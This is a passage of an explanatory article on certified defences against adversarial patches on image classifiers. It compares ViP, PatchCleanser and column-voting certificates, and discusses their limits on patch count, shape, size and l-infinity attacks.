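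*ViP* also covers an easier task, called certified detection, in which the defence may raise an alarm instead of giving an answer. It slides a mask over the image and answers only if the network gives every masked version the same label. On ImageNet this certifies 74.6% of images against 2% patches. The paper reports a clean accuracy of 83.7%, but this seems to be the network's accuracy without the alarm. A clean image also sets off the alarm if its masked versions get different labels, so about 9% of images would get a false alarm even though the network classifies them correctly. An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose, which could be enough to stop a car that has no driver to take over.

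*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) divides the defences that recover the correct label into voting and masking, and reports that masking still performs better at certification when only the top prediction counts. *CertMask* (2025) also uses masking, with a set of masks designed to cover patches optimally.

### What the proof leaves out

The column certificate assumes a single patch. The same argument extends to several patches, but the required lead grows quickly. Two patches 23 pixels wide, each covering 1% of the image, can touch 82 columns of width 19, so the winning class must lead by more than 164 votes out of 224. PatchCleanser handles two such patches with pairs of masks. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, it certified 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one patch of the same total area. ViP's detection method, which gives a weaker guarantee,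 certified 33.3% against two patches of up to 33 pixels each.

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, use a network that filters out regions that look corrupted. They report 79.8% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under four 1% patches at once. The 46.3% is robust accuracy under one known attack, so it can't be ranked against the certified figures. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) separates out some tokens and applies random transformations to them. Testing such a defence requires an attack that averages over the random choices.

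The certificate also depends on the patch's shape, because the column rule considers only width. A certificate for a 32-pixel patch also covers a full-height strip 32 pixels wide, which is 14% of the image. But a patch 100 pixels wide and five high can't be certified, even though it covers only 1% of the image. It touches 118 columns, so the lead would have to exceed 236 votes, and there are only 224. Voting over rows would handle this patch but would have the same problem with tall ones. PatchCleanser can use masks of six shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. This reduced its certified accuracy from 68.2% for squares to 49.8%, again on 500 images.

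The method also has a hard limit on patch size. With 19-pixel columns, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a prediction against a patch at least 94 pixels wide. The limit is in image pixels, so a sticker that is under it from a distance can exceed it as the camera gets closer.

Small changes spread over the whole image touch every column, so the proof doesn't cover the l-infinity attacks that most adversarial training targets. Levine and Feizi tested the smoothed network on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a 50-step gradient attack of this kind, and it was somewhat less accurate under attack than an undefended network. A defender who expects both patch and l-infinity attacks would need a second defence, and neither Levine and Feizi nor Salman and colleagues tested a combination.
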